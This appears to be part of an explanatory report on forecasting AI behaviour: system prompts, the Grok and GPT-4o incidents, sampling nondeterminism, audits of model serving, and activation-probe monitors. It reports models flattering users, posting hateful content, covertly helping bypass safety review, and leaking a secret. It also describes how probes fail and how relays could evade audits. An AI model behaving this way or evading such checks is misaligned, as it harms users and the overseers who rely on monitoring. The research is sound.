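In *StateWise* (2026), a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, declined sooner. It followed 88.7% of the rules in force in its first reply and 65.3% in its eighth. The paper also tested a system prompt that asked the model to write out the current rules before each answer. The lists were correct only 0.3% of the time, and the model followed the rules less often than it did without the instruction, although someone reading the prompt would have expected an improvement.

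Researchers disagree about how far adherence declines. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarizes work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the system prompt receives less of the model's attention as other text accumulates. *Drift No More?* (2025) treats drift as a random process that stays within bounds instead of getting steadily worse. Even if drift levels off, tests of a model's first replies will overstate how well it follows the system prompt later in a conversation.

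### Grok's instructions

In May 2025, xAI's Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's explanation that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorization, bypassing the usual review, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Anyone who read the changed prompt could probably have predicted the subject, though perhaps not that Grok would raise it when someone asked about business software. But no outsider could read it, because xAI started publishing Grok's prompts only after this incident.

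Publishing Grok's system prompt did not prevent another incident. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (KOST 103.5, 2025) quotes an apology in which the Grok team blamed an update to code upstream of the bot. The team said the update was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model".

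xAI then ran experiments, including removing parts of the instructions, to find the text responsible. Willison (2025), a blog by the programmer Simon Willison, reproduces the findings. xAI identified three lines. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third asked for engaging replies like a human's. According to xAI, the line about tone led Grok to go along with hateful posts in the same thread.

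The line about giving offense is an obvious warning sign. The other two could appear in any social media bot's prompt, and the harm they caused depended on what users had already written. A forecaster would have needed to run the prompt on hostile threads to see that harm.

The published prompts were also incomplete. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* notes that the line about political correctness never appeared in the history of xAI's repository. The history included a similar instruction, but not the one xAI blamed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI said after the incident that it would publish the new prompt.

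That month, Grok 4 also sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on a topic when users asked for its opinion. The system prompt's instructions apparently didn't cause this. In a statement quoted by Willison, xAI attributed the searches to the model's own reasoning that it had no opinion as an AI, but that xAI had made it. xAI changed the prompt to counter the behavior.

### A cause outside the prompt

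OpenAI had a similar experience in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem mainly to training. The company had made several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

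The usual tests did not catch the problem. Evaluations of the model's behavior generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

ChatGPT's system prompt was secret, but someone had extracted the versions from before and after OpenAI's first fix. Willison (2025) compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt included the instruction "try to match the user's vibe". An OpenAI employee had blamed the system message, and Willison at first presented this prompt as the cause. OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase was not responsible. Having the prompt made the forecast worse here, because the phrase was a plausible but wrong explanation.

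The replacement prompt told ChatGPT to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI added this instruction because ChatGPT was flattering users, and used the prompt to limit the harm while it restored the previous model, which took about a day. Someone who read the prompt during that time might have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT didn't flatter people. Instructions like this one are weak evidence of good behavior and sometimes fairly good evidence that a developer has noticed a problem.

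### Testing one line at a time

An outsider who can run a prompt can also measure a behavior's counterfactual sensitivity to each line by removing that line and checking how much less often the behavior occurs.

*Would this change your answer?* automates this kind of experiment. An AI agent looks for an unexpected behavior, edits the context in 5 to 15 ways, and typically collects 30 replies to each version. An investigation costs about $1 to $2, excluding the cost of running the model under study. In two of the published examples, the agent traced the behavior to a single line in the system prompt.

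In one case, a model helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review and legal oversight. The agent attributed this to a line in the system prompt telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". Without the line, the model consistently responded differently. If that result is based on the usual 30 replies, the model could still behave the original way up to about 10% of the time without the line.

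A reader of this prompt would probably have expected blunt answers. The word "honest" might have suggested the model would object to a cover-up. Someone who worried that "bold" could weaken the model's caution would have had reason to test it, but not enough to predict this action.

In the other example, a model whose system prompt told it to respond with "NO other text" invented a file name for a tool call. Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. This was easier to foresee, since a model that can write only a tool call can't ask for missing information. But someone reading the prompt would still have had to think of a request that left out the file name.

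The researchers chose these examples by hand from behaviors that the agent had flagged as unexpected, so the examples don't show how often one line has such an effect. *Would this change your answer?* also warns that many of the agent's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. The measured effects of the edits are more reliable.

### Which forecasts a published prompt improves

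A model can follow a prompt closely without the prompt improving forecasts, because the model might have done the same thing without the instruction. Canaverde and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only rules that at least 70% of replies broke when the rule wasn't stated. Knowing such a rule greatly improves a forecast of the first reply, but it helps less once the replies reveal the rule. For example, after one or two replies entirely in capital letters, anyone can see the pattern without the prompt.

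Reading the system prompt should have the greatest advantage over reading past outputs when a rule rarely applies. Suppose a shop's chatbot is instructed to refuse refunds above $500, and a request for a larger refund comes up in one conversation in 1,000. A tester who reads 200 typical conversations has an 18% chance of seeing such a request, but with the prompt, the tester can try one immediately.

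To predict a model's next action in a known context by rerunning the model, a forecaster needs the system prompt. A researcher can paste Anthropic's published prompt into an API request and continue a conversation from there. The result will be less reliable for a chat that used web search, because that chat had a different prompt and included tools whose descriptions Anthropic doesn't publish.

A forecaster can learn little from a system prompt about how often a behavior will occur across a deployment without a realistic sample of conversations, including long ones. The prompt is most useful for predicting the effect of an update when the update changes the prompt itself. Comparing two versions shows which lines to test, but it would have revealed nothing about the training changes behind the April update to GPT-4o.

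A published prompt can reveal hidden behavior caused by an instruction that an operator or employee added, like the one in Grok's prompt in May 2025. It can't reveal a backdoor in the weights or an instruction missing from the published copy, though follow-up questions to the model may sometimes detect a missing instruction that is hostile. After the July incident, Willison suggested that xAI's repository should update automatically whenever the company deploys a new prompt, since the manual process had failed.

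## Sampling settings and the serving system

A forecaster who has a model's weights, system prompt and conversation may still fail to reproduce the reply a user received. Software picks each token partly at random, and the serving system can slightly change the model's token scores from one request to the next. The provider may also be running a different model from the one it disclosed.

### Temperature and top-p

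Lowering the temperature $T$ shifts probability toward the highest-scoring tokens. Top-p then keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least p, and the software rescales those probabilities to add up to 1. The table applies both settings to the earlier example of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0.

| Token's score | $T=1$ | $T=0.5$ | $T=1$, top-p 0.8 | $T=0.5$, top-p 0.8 |
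|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0 | 0 |

At a temperature of 1, the top token's probability is below 0.8, so the software keeps two tokens. At 0.5, the top token's probability is above 0.8, so the software keeps only that token and the choice is no longer random. Without top-p, two independent draws would pick the same token 51% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 77% of the time at 0.5.

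### Small differences over a long run

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and a second run has a 98% chance of repeating each one. The chance that the second run repeats all of them is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%.

*Agentic Security* (2026), which covers AI tools that probe software for weaknesses, gives the general rule that if each decision has a probability of at most $\kappa$ of recurring, two runs agree on all $L$ decisions with a probability of at most $\kappa^L$. Two customers had noticed the effect when repeated scans of unchanged code produced different numbers of findings. The paper recommends having ordinary code make some of the decisions, which it considers far more effective than lowering the temperature. The formula alone doesn't show that either method is better. In the 50-step example, halving either the number of decisions or the chance of a mismatch at each step raises the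 chance of a full match to 60%. The recommendation depends on the paper's view that a lower temperature makes each decision only a little more consistent.

Many mismatches don't matter, because an agent can word its thoughts differently and still do the same thing. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times at a temperature of 1. The final messages were identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons. The sequences of tools the models used were much more alike, with an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The details the models passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, scored 0.69.

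Agents that varied their tools also failed more often. They completed 90.2% of tasks correctly where the tool sequences were most consistent and 61.2% where they were least consistent. Variation in the details had no clear relationship with success, but it isn't always safe, since it could change an email's recipient. The simulated tools always gave the same response to the same request, so agents using real tools probably vary more.

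### Why temperature 0 still varies

At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so identical requests should get identical replies, but they often don't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces most of the variation to rounding and server load.

Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. A model's scores come from very long sums, which the chips split into parts. How they split them can depend on the *batch size*, the number of requests the server is processing together. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the model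 then continues from different text.

The lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

The lab then rewrote the relevant code to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The new code was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a speed test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used serving program, adopted the approach.

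Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that even with unmodified software, repeated runs matched to the last bit when the chip type, software, number format, division of work between chips and batch size were all the same. The only exceptions came from code, used for some compressed models, that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. The content of other users' requests made no difference. Most of the variation at a temperature of 0 is therefore not random and could be predicted by someone who knew these details, but providers rarely disclose them.

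Rounding matters more for models that reason at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025) found that small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and change a model's accuracy.

### How much agents vary between runs

The largest measurement is in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), which tested three open models on 500 real programming problems, using two agent frameworks and two temperatures. It ran each combination of model, framework and temperature ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across combinations. A temperature of 0 did not reduce this gap.

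It did delay the first difference between runs. For DeepSWE, a model trained for programming, the median moved from token 5 to token 56, which is still very early in a run of thousands of tokens. In one pair of runs at a temperature of 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in the first run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the second. The first run searched a single file and eventually put its fix in the wrong place. The second searched the whole folder and solved the problem.

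Newer studies seem to disagree about how much results vary between repeated runs. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 113 of 980 web programming tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail when the same model attempted them twice at a temperature of 0, and 12.7% switched with another model. But in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), overall scores from three full runs of a test had a standard deviation of only 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Some of that variation probably came from the grader, since regrading the same runs produced a similar spread.

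These results are compatible because most of the switches cancel out in the total. If 113 tasks switch and each is equally likely to go either way, the total will typically change by about $\sqrt{113}$, or 11 tasks, which is 1.1 points out of 100. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) makes the same point about web agents, which can get nearly the same overall score in two runs while succeeding at different tasks. An auditor can therefore predict an agent's failure rate far more reliably than its result on a particular task. With 11.5% of outcomes switching, even a forecaster who knew each task's exact chance of success would get between 6% and 11.5% of individual outcomes wrong.

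The amount of variation also differs by task. In *ContractBench* (2026), which tests agents under time and rate limits, eight tasks accounted for most of it, and the other 25 gave essentially the same result every time. Rerunning a task a few times can show whether its results vary, and some researchers have trained models to predict this from a single run.

### Settings outsiders rarely see

A user of a programming interface can often choose the temperature but not the seed. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most providers either don't offer control over the seed or don't keep results the same when their infrastructure changes. Several other choices can be harder to see:

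- *Reasoning effort* governs how much a model reasons before it answers. Testers often report results for one level, as Apollo Research did for Astra, and a forecaster needs to know whether users get the same level.
- *Routing* decides which model handles a request. It matters most with relays, which resell access to many companies' models through one interface and can quietly send some requests to a cheaper model.
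- *Quantization* stores numbers at lower precision to save memory and money. Karvonen and colleagues found that small deviations in serving often leave over 95% of tokens unchanged, given the same preceding text and seed. But if 5% of tokens change, a 100-token reply has less than a 1% chance of staying the same throughout.

Serving errors can also have large effects. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 bug at Anthropic that stopped the system from choosing the most likely tokens for weeks before it was detected. Some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. They also cite tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2. At some of these companies, the model's tool use was only a 61% to 72% match with the reference version's. Serving software can also make a developer's own forecasts wrong, as probably happened when OpenAI failed to foresee calculator hacking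 in GPT-5.4.

Providers also change their systems without announcing it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 model services from ten providers. Every hour they sent each service the letter "x", requested one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. The average was 0.86 changes per service per year. At that rate, a service would have about a one in three chance of changing within six months of an audit. Rates ranged from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 changes per service per year at Fireworks.

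The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Two of the providers the researchers contacted declined to share details, and two others did not reply. In tests on 290 deliberately altered versions of small models, the method had an average AUROC of 0.915, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, disclosed the probabilities the method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) works without them by looking for prompts where a model's top choices are nearly tied, so that a small change in the model visibly shifts its answers.

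### Testing which model is being served

A user who pays a relay for access to a model can test whether the relay is serving that model by comparing its answers with those from the official service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five simple prompts that ask for a choice from a fixed set, such as a number or a color. Models have different favorites even when they are supposed to choose at random. For each prompt, the test compares 1,000 official answers with 50 from the relay.

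For each prompt, a chi-squared test gives a p-value $p_j$, the chance of a difference at least this large if both services behaved identically. The researchers then combine the five values:

$$S = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right] \qquad\qquad p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan S$$

A prompt with $p_j = 0.5$ adds nothing to the sum, while one with $p_j = 0.001$ adds about 318. If four prompts show no difference ($p_j = 0.5$) and a fifth has $p_j = 0.001$, the combined p-value is 0.005, so a single revealing prompt is enough for the test to flag the relay.

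The test covered 16 models, each posing as every other. For the four models tested at different sample sizes, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, and each audit cost less than five cents. With only ten answers per prompt, accuracy fell to 91.5% for GLM-5.3. Only one in 16 of the cases averaged was an honest relay, so accuracy is a poor measure of the false alarm rate, which the test is designed to limit to 5%. At that rate, if 20 of 1,000 relays cheat and the test catches them all, it will also flag about 49 honest ones.

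A flag doesn't prove that the relay swapped the model, either. Changing the system prompt or other settings sometimes triggered a flag even when the model was the same. A dishonest relay could also avoid a flag by recognizing the test prompts and sending only those to the real model.

Ordinary benchmark scores are weaker evidence. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that if a provider doesn't disclose its temperature, an auditor can't tell whether a low score comes from that setting or from a substitute model. For open models, the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) gets more information from each reply by checking it against a trusted copy of the model. The test detected a compressed version of Gemma 2 9B more reliably than earlier tests, including when the provider used that version for only some requests. According to Karvonen and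 colleagues, however, it has trouble detecting milder, 8-bit compression.

### Recomputing the answer

An auditor who has the weights can check the computation. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the provider and the auditor use the same seed, and the auditor recomputes the choice of each token. When their tokens differ, the auditor uses its own scores to measure how far the provider's token falls below the one it chose. A tiny gap is probably due to rounding, while large or frequent gaps suggest something else differs. The table gives the AUROC for telling honest from altered serving of Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models they tested.

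| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The cache holds intermediate results that the model reuses. The small change in temperature was the hardest to detect, but a few thousand tokens were enough when both sides used the same hardware and software.

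At a temperature of 0 the auditor needs no seed, so anyone can spot-check a public service for an open model. Karvonen and colleagues checked five providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way in November 2025. Groq and SiliconFlow were close to what they advertised, and the other three diverged more. At least two of these were using an older conversation format and system prompt, which may explain much of the difference. A provider could cheat this check by serving the real model only when a user requests a temperature of 0.

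Cankaya proposes removing the tolerance for rounding. If the provider records its batch size, hardware and software, an auditor can reproduce the computation exactly, and any mismatch counts as a failure. A program running on ordinary processors reproduced, bit for bit, the computation of a small Qwen model run on several types of Nvidia chip, so the auditor may not need the same hardware.

None of this helps users who can't get the weights, and most leading models don't release them. In principle, a provider could keep the weights secret and supply a cryptographic proof that it used them. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports overheads below 1% for a scheme in which the provider commits to its intermediate results and the auditor checks a selection of them. In *Beyond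 Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, and rated none adequate against a provider with the resources of a state.

### Spread and direction

Temperature never changes which token is most likely to come next, but it can change a model's most common behavior, because several openings can lead to the same behavior. Suppose a reply can begin with one of three tokens. One has a score of 2 and leads to a refusal, and the other two each have a score of 1.5 and lead to compliance. The model refuses 45% of the time at a temperature of 1, 58% at 0.5, and always at 0.

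Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature had a large effect on one model, DeepSWE. It solved 31.4% of problems at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0 with one agent framework, and 34.4% and 19.2% with the other. Qwen3-32B's score in the second framework fell only from 23.9% to 22.3% when the temperature dropped from 0.6 to 0. Devstral 2 showed no clear change, but its temperature dropped only from 0.2 to 0.

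Temperature and top-p mostly indicate how much a model's behavior varies, and they are little help in predicting what it tends to do. Nobody can tell from a temperature of 0.7 whether an agent will forward a confidential file. The settings are useful to someone who can also run the model, since rerunning DeepSWE at the wrong temperature would have given a success rate that was off by 11 to 15 points.

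Routing, quantization and reasoning effort can more directly affect which way a model's behavior shifts, because they change the model, its scores or the reasoning that leads to an action. Knowing the name of a setting still isn't enough to predict its effect, so a forecaster who learns that a provider uses 4-bit weights, for example, should test the 4-bit version to see which answers change.

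## Activations: predicting behavior before the model writes

A model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first token. The activations from that step depend on the weights and the context but not on the temperature or the seed. If these activations contain information about the reply, a monitor could use them to predict what the model will do and stop it before it acts. The usual tool for making this prediction is a probe.

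### How a probe works

Suppose an auditor wants to predict whether a model will refuse a request. The auditor runs the model on a few thousand requests, saves the activations at the last token of each prompt, and notes whether the model went on to refuse. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the activations at one layer and one token are a list of about 4,000 numbers, $h$. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

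$$P(\text{refusal}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Fitting the probe means choosing the coefficients $w$ and the constant $b$ that make the observed outcomes most likely. If $h$ had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the fitted values were $w = (1.5, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$, the sum would be 1.5, which gives a predicted 82% chance of refusal. The auditor then tests the probe on requests not used in the fitting.

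A probe's accuracy depends on which layer and which token its activations come from. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, found that probes on early layers worked poorly, and that whether middle or late layers worked better depended on the task. In one set of reading questions, probes on the first quarter of the question did little better than guessing, and accuracy jumped near the final tokens.

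### Forecasts with a limit on errors

Ashok and May read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt, in layer 18 of 32. In their main experiment, the model wrote an explanation before choosing an answer, and a probe had to predict that answer from the activations. Some of the predictions were unreliable, so they used *conformal prediction*, a method for deciding when a prediction is reliable enough to use.

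The standard version needs a set of validation cases with known outcomes. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability the probe gave to the true outcome, so a low score means a good forecast. With 99 cases and a permitted error rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th lowest score. A new case from the same mix is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of scoring at or below the cutoff. If the forecaster lists every outcome that would score at or below the cutoff, the list will contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time.

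Such a list can contain several outcomes or none. Ashok and May wanted a single prediction, so they looked for the lowest confidence level $q$ at which the probe's validation forecasts were at least 90% accurate:

$$\frac{\text{correct forecasts with confidence} \geq q}{\text{all forecasts with confidence} \geq q} \geq 0.9$$

If $q$ is 0.8 and the probe gives refusal a probability of 0.95, the system predicts a refusal. If the probability is 0.6, the system makes no prediction and the model writes its reply as usual.

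Across 27 datasets, accepting the confident forecasts and skipping the explanation cut computing costs by 65% on average. Accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. The method also worked on other behaviors, but the share of cases in which the probe was confident varied a lot:

| Behavior | Share of cases with a forecast |
|---|---|
| Refusing a malicious request | 83% |
| Declining an unanswerable question | 44% on one dataset, 15% on another |
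| Breaking a required JSON format | Over 8% on two datasets, none on a third |
| Giving a low-confidence answer | About 4% |

Forecasts of refusing or declining were over 90% accurate. On the JSON test, accuracy fell as low as 84%, below the 90% target. Ashok and May describe their error bound as provable, but the standard proof applies to lists of outcomes and holds on average over all cases. It doesn't fully carry over to a cutoff chosen for doing well on the validation data, and it assumes that new cases come from the same mix as the validation cases.

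The probes could not predict whether the model's answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can't detect an error that the model has no information about. They also report that longer replies were harder to predict, but the correlation was only −0.06.

The version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* published at NeurIPS 2025 reports that an early-warning system built on the probes reduced successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) by 91%. The system's benefit also depends on how many harmless requests it blocks, since blocking every request would reduce jailbreaks by 100%. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), for example, probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful in a set the researchers had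 not designed themselves.

### How much the words already reveal

Those false alarms suggest that a probe can rely on a prompt's subject or wording, which anyone can read without the activations. To measure what the activations add, researchers need to train a text classifier on the same examples and compare it with the probe.

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations predict its success on math problems better than the text alone. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to reason step by step, and trained a probe (a small neural network) on the activations to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Half the answers were correct, so guessing would have scored 50%. Before the model had written anything, the probe was 60% to 76.4% accurate across six combinations of model and dataset. BERT, an older language model given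 only the text, was 53.5% to 69.1% accurate. The probe outscored BERT by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points, and by 4.3 on average.

The gain was smaller still in a test with AI agents. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tests an agent that holds a secret, such as a password-like token for deploying software, which its operator has told it never to share. A second agent asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refuses several times and then gives in. A probe reads the first agent's activations just before each reply or tool call to predict whether that step will leak the secret.

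Since leaks are more common in early rounds, Raghav compared each leaking step only with other steps from the same scenario and round. On new episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98. A commercial monitoring model that read the conversation without any training on these leaks scored 0.75. Most of the probe's advantage over that model came from the labeled examples, since a simple classifier trained on the same labeled steps scored 0.96 using only which words appeared in the latest message.

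Many probe experiments don't compare the probe with a text classifier. In their main results, Ashok and May compare their probes with chance, but a text classifier might also predict well which requests a model will refuse as malicious. A forecaster who has labeled examples but no activations can sometimes do better than a probe by training a predictor on the model's replies to follow-up questions, as in *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*.

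### Unfamiliar inputs

A probe is most useful, and most likely to fail, on inputs unlike those the auditor has already tested. When Ashok and May tested probes on datasets they had left out of training, the probes cut computation by 81% on average, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points, whereas it had risen slightly on familiar data. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different datasets. Still, a larger saving means the system accepted more of the probe's forecasts, so the probe was probably too confident on unfamiliar data.

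Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to find activations that would remain informative when the inputs changed. They looked for activations that the model uses to work out its answer, whereas an ordinary probe uses anything that correlates with the outcome.

In one of their tasks, Llama 3 8B must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. A correct method compares the price with each limit and answers yes only if it passes both tests. To find where the model stores the result, the researchers copied part of its activations from one question into its run on another. If the answer changed as the method predicts, for example from no to yes when the copied activations came from a question where the price was within the limits, that part held the result.

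They then used these activations in two ways to predict whether an answer would be correct:

- *Counterfactual simulation* copies the stored result from a new question into runs on several questions that the model is known to answer correctly. If the answers change as they should, the model probably used its normal method on the new question. (The exercise of the same name for human readers is a different test.)
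- *Value probing* trains a classifier to read the stored result, such as "within the limits" or "outside them", and uses the classifier's confidence as the forecast. Low confidence suggests that the model did not compute the result properly.

The table shows AUROC on four tasks, first on familiar inputs and then after a change that should not affect the correct answer.

| Task and change | Model's own token probabilities | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
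|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency sign | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Who receives an object in a sentence, another language | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, rephrased prompt | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

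Across all five tasks and ten changes, the ordinary probe's average score fell from 0.88 to 0.71. In one case its score dropped to 0.44, worse than guessing. Value probing started lower, at 0.77, but fell only to 0.75. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten changes.

Neither of the new methods needs examples of wrong answers, which helps when failures are rare. But counterfactual simulation uses the answer the model gave, so it checks an existing answer instead of forecasting one. It also takes several extra runs and requires researchers to know how the model solves the task. Nobody has a verified account of how an agent decides whether to forward a confidential file, for example. Researchers also know very little about how models answer exam questions on mixed subjects, and on familiar inputs of that kind the method did no better than the model's own token probabilities.

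A simpler option is to place an ordinary probe on the activations that hold the result. This raised the probe's average score on the changed inputs from 0.71 to 0.78, so finding the right location helps even without the rest of the method.

### Models that reason before they act

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens between reading the prompt and acting, and that text can change the outcome. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* whether activations from before the reasoning still predict success. They ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on math problems at three levels of reasoning effort and took its most common answer from five attempts.

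| Reasoning effort | Correct answers | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, nonlinear probe | AUROC, words of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe got worse as the model reasoned more, and its lead over a predictor that used only the question's words shrank from 0.10 to 0.06. The nonlinear probe mostly recovered at high effort, which might mean the information was still there in a more complicated form. But when the probes had to predict the model's success rate on each problem instead of just right or wrong, the nonlinear probe did far worse than the linear one. On programming problems, the linear probe stayed close to 0.7 at every level of reasoning effort.

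Some of a model's choices seem easier to predict than whether it will succeed. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether a model would call a tool, such as a search function. The probes' AUROC was above 0.90 before any reasoning, for two small reasoning models on two benchmarks. It dipped early in the reasoning and was nearly perfect by the end. Part of the early result may come from the prompt, because some prompts list no tools and others list only irrelevant ones. Esakkiraja and colleagues do not report how well a text classifier would do.

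The researchers also tested whether the signal influences the action. They took the model's average activations before tool calls, subtracted the average before no-tool replies, and added the difference to its activations during a new run. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music, but with the difference added, it set the volume to 100. On one benchmark, adding the difference at the strongest setting turned 62% of this model's no-tool replies into tool calls, while adding a difference based on an unrelated decision had no effect.

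This is good evidence that the activations affect the choice, but weaker evidence that the model had decided before reasoning, because the researchers kept adding the difference while the model wrote its trace. In *Why2Speak* (2026), activations barely predicted whether the model would act or abstain until the reasoning ended. AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through three quarters of the trace, close to a text classifier's 0.63, then rose to 0.976 at the end. By then the activations may only reflect what the model had just written.

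In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answer from activations along the reasoning traces of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Linear probes on a single token did little better than guessing, because the information was not always at the same place in the trace. They switched to *attention probes*, which learn a weight $a_t$ for each token and classify the weighted average of the activations, $\sum_t a_t h_t$.

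On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the attention probe could often predict the model's final answer near the start of the trace. On one question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident from the beginning, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the probe was much less accurate at first and improved gradually as the model reasoned. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

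These results don't establish how much the activations add. The text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the answer much later in the trace than the probe did, but it was told to report an answer only when the trace pointed to one. If it had been allowed to solve the questions itself, it would probably have matched DeepSeek-R1's answer on many easy ones. Boppana and colleagues also tried cutting off the trace and making the model answer immediately. This method needs no activations, and on MMLU it revealed the answer far earlier than the monitor did, much as the probe had.

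### How early the warning comes

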